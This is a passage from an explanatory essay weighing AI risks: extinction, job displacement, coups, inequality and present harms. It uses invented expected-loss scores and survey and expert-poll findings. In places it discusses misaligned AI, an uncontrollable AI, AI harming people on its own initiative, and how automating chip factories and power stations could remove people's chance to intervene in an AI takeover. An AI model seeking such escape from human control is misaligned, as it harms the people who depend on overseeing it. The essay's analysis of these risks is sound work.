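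The score becomes far larger if the loss includes all the people who would never be born. With a loss of 10,000, even a 1% chance of extinction scores 100. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks that neglecting future generations favours a tiny minority over the vast majority of people. They reply that people who never exist are not wronged by it. How far extinction outranks unemployment therefore depends partly on an old ethical dispute about whether to count people who would never be born.

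In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers and industry leaders in calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In their statement, quoted in full in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), they compared this risk with pandemics and nuclear war but did not rank it above unemployment or coups.

### The case for present harms

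In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that harms AI is already causing should take priority, because governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers have limited time. These harms include AI's effects on workers and privacy, and biased decisions. They support some research on extinction risk but do not think it should be a global priority.

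They compare the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, it outranks everything else however unlikely it is. The comparison is a good objection to calculations with infinities, but not to multiplying a 10% chance by a large finite loss. Their argument therefore depends on their view that extinction is extremely unlikely. Their main reason is that AI needs people to mine metals, make chips and maintain power stations. They think automating all of this would take a long time and that each major step would give people a chance to intervene.

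Jecker and colleagues add that many warnings about extinction come from technology leaders with a financial interest in AI. They worry that these warnings distract people from sharing AI's benefits fairly and protecting disadvantaged groups as it spreads. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people that tested whether the public is distracted in this way. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms.

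Lawmakers may still have to choose which harm to reduce. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models, which might help prevent an uncontrollable AI but could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies.

Job loss is hard to classify under this view, because some workers have already lost their jobs to AI but mass economic irrelevance is still a forecast. Anyone who gave strict priority to present harms would probably put unlawful benefit decisions first, because Robodebt's victims are much easier to identify than people who have lost work to AI. Such a strict rule would also be risky. Health services stockpile vaccines before an epidemic because it is too late to start once the disease has spread, and a country may similarly need to protect people's influence before they lose it.

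### Job loss as a neglected extreme risk

Jess Whittlestone questions the distinction between job loss as an everyday problem and human extinction as an extreme one. She recalls a 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that Sam Altman's warning about the survival of humanity might have been about jobs. People on Twitter mocked the remark. Two years later, Whittlestone wondered whether the two threats were so different, since people whose work nobody needed might lose control of the resources they need to survive.

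She suspects that people who worry about extreme risks neglect job loss because they think it is outside their field or already gets enough attention. Jobs are a politically promising part of AI policy, but the writer Anton Leicht had pointed out a shortage of good proposals, and she says this neglect may be one reason for it. Plenty of people discuss AI and jobs, but she thinks hardly anyone asks how to keep job loss from leaving humanity powerless.

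That concern could change which jobs a government protects. A government that could keep 100,000 jobs from being automated might choose lorry drivers if it were worried about lost incomes, since many of them would struggle to find other work. If it were worried about human control, it might choose soldiers, judges and power-station operators instead, because they can refuse dangerous or unlawful orders. Whittlestone suggests considering whether some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure should stay human for this reason. She also sees a possible alliance with groups representing people who are already marginalised, such as disabled people, because both need ways for people to have power without a job.

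Her complaint now looks too strong for job loss in general, since hundreds of economists and AI researchers have called for urgent work on it. The complaint still fits much of the debate about power, because most proposals for displaced workers address their income rather than their power.

### Whether the harms are separate

Displacement could remove a defence against coups, so ranking the harms can mislead if it implies that each can be dealt with on its own. In March 1920, during the Kapp Putsch, rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and Germany's elected government fled. About 12 million workers went on strike, many officials refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines had run the trains, power stations and ministries, the strike would have stopped very little.

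A coup can in turn block help for people who have lost their income. After the Chilean army overthrew the elected government in 1973, the new regime closed Congress, banned strikes and returned part of the land that earlier governments had redistributed. Displaced workers relying on a new tax to fund their support could likewise lose that help if a ruler closed parliament before it passed the tax.

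Job loss could make an AI takeover easier. Richards and colleagues find it reassuring that AI depends on people to maintain its power stations and chip factories. Companies that replaced those workers with machines would remove that protection, perhaps only to save on wages.

These links can change the result of the invented comparison. Suppose a seizure of power has a 12% chance if displacement happens and 2% if it doesn't. Displacement still has a 30% chance, so the overall chance of a seizure is still 5%. Suppose also that an elected government could correct 90% of the harm from displacement, but only 10% would be corrected after a seizure.

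Preventing displacement would then avoid 2.9 points of loss directly and another 2.2 by making a seizure less likely, for a total of 5.1. Preventing a seizure would avoid 3.6 points directly and another 1.4 by keeping redistribution possible, for a total of 5.0. The two totals are almost equal, whereas when the harms were treated as separate, a seizure scored more than twice as high as easily corrected displacement (3.6 to 1.5).

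Ranking policies may therefore be more useful than ranking harms. A rule that military AI must refuse unlawful orders would help protect elections and the welfare payments that depend on them. Scoring policies only on how much they reduce poverty would overstate the value of a basic income that officials could withdraw at will.

### What the public and experts worry about

Opinion surveys can show whether the public shares experts' priorities, though they can't settle how serious a harm is. In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked American adults how much risk they saw in various consequences of AI. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), the share who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions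 without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction. The poll had 2,545 respondents, though some questions went to only half of them.

People may have taken "high risk" to mean likely, regardless of how bad the outcome would be. The third who saw a high risk of extinction could consider it far more important than unemployment. The political divide was also wider on inequality than on jobs. Majorities in every partisan group saw a high risk to jobs, but 66% of Democrats and only 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality.

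The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC instead asked 2,140 American adults about the government's priorities between 24 and 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Respondents could call every goal very important, so the poll does not show which they would give up if they had to choose.

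In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults a week earlier, most feared that AI would harm people on its own initiative, and even more feared that people would use it to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Many were also worried about jobs, and those who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects.

Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. This is compatible with the 65% in the ABC poll, because people can expect many others to lose their jobs without expecting to lose their own.

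The most detailed survey of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), consulted 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing those of others. For each risk they knew well, they estimated the chance of different levels of harm by 2030, first if governments and companies took no new measures and then if they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

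With such efforts, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 11% for inequality and unemployment, 11% for the centralisation of power and 9% for misaligned AI. Without new measures, the figures were 18% for centralised power and about 17% for misaligned AI. On average, they thought practical efforts could prevent about two fifths of the catastrophic risk from centralised power, far more than the tenth in the invented example. But preventing a seizure of power is different from undoing one, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work.

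These percentages don't fairly compare how bad the harms would be, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. Two million workers who each lost $50,000 in pay would together lose $100 billion. An 11% chance of such a loss is less alarming than a 9% chance of a million deaths. The categories also overlap, since the description of centralised power includes greater inequality and the unfair sharing of AI's benefits.

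Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to name the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the centralisation of power with 24%. Inequality and unemployment were not in the top five. The experts were not a random sample, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters.

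European experts gave a similar order in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which asked about risks to democratic societies. Concentration of power concerned 55% of them, disinformation 46%, algorithmic discrimination 41% and economic disruption 32%. The focus on democracy may have steered them towards power and away from jobs. Several said they were more concerned about harms in the near and medium term than about threats to humanity's existence.

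Earlier polls used the wording of the 2023 statement on extinction. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Neither figure measures how many respondents would have put extinction ahead of job loss, since the statement doesn't mention jobs.

### "We Must Act Now"

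On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement about AI and the economy (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. The signatories agreed that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They named large-scale job displacement as a possible risk and major gains in living standards as a possible benefit. They called on economists, governments and technology leaders to study these effects and build institutions that would steer AI towards complementing people.

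The signatories did not predict mass unemployment. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* points out that the text is conditional throughout and includes no specific policies. The signatories did not endorse a basic income, a tax on AI or a slowdown in its development, and they did not rank job loss above coups or extinction. The text does not mention people losing political influence.

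This caution helps explain how people with very different forecasts could sign the statement. Daron Acemoglu, who has predicted very small productivity gains from AI, signed alongside Brynjolfsson, who told Fortune that many of those projections puzzled him. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, describes the statement as a demand for better ways to see what is coming. Staff from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed, so signing doesn't imply agreement about how to regulate those companies.

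Some signatories went further in their individual comments. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for democratic choices because leaving the outcome to market forces risked "leaving most citizens behind", according to Global News' *‘We must act now’ on AI’s economic impacts, says economists*. Agrawal warned that AI could severely concentrate wealth and said the outcome depended on how people redesigned their political and economic systems. Korinek argued that waiting for certainty would mean acting too late. These comments are closer to the fear of marginalisation, but the other signatories did not endorse them.

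The shared text favours AI that complements people, which would give employers a reason to hire them. Taxes and shared ownership would instead support people whom employers no longer wanted. In Korinek's own model with Suh, wages collapse once machines can do every task, so complementing people might protect them only for a time. The signatories did not say how people should keep their income or influence after that.
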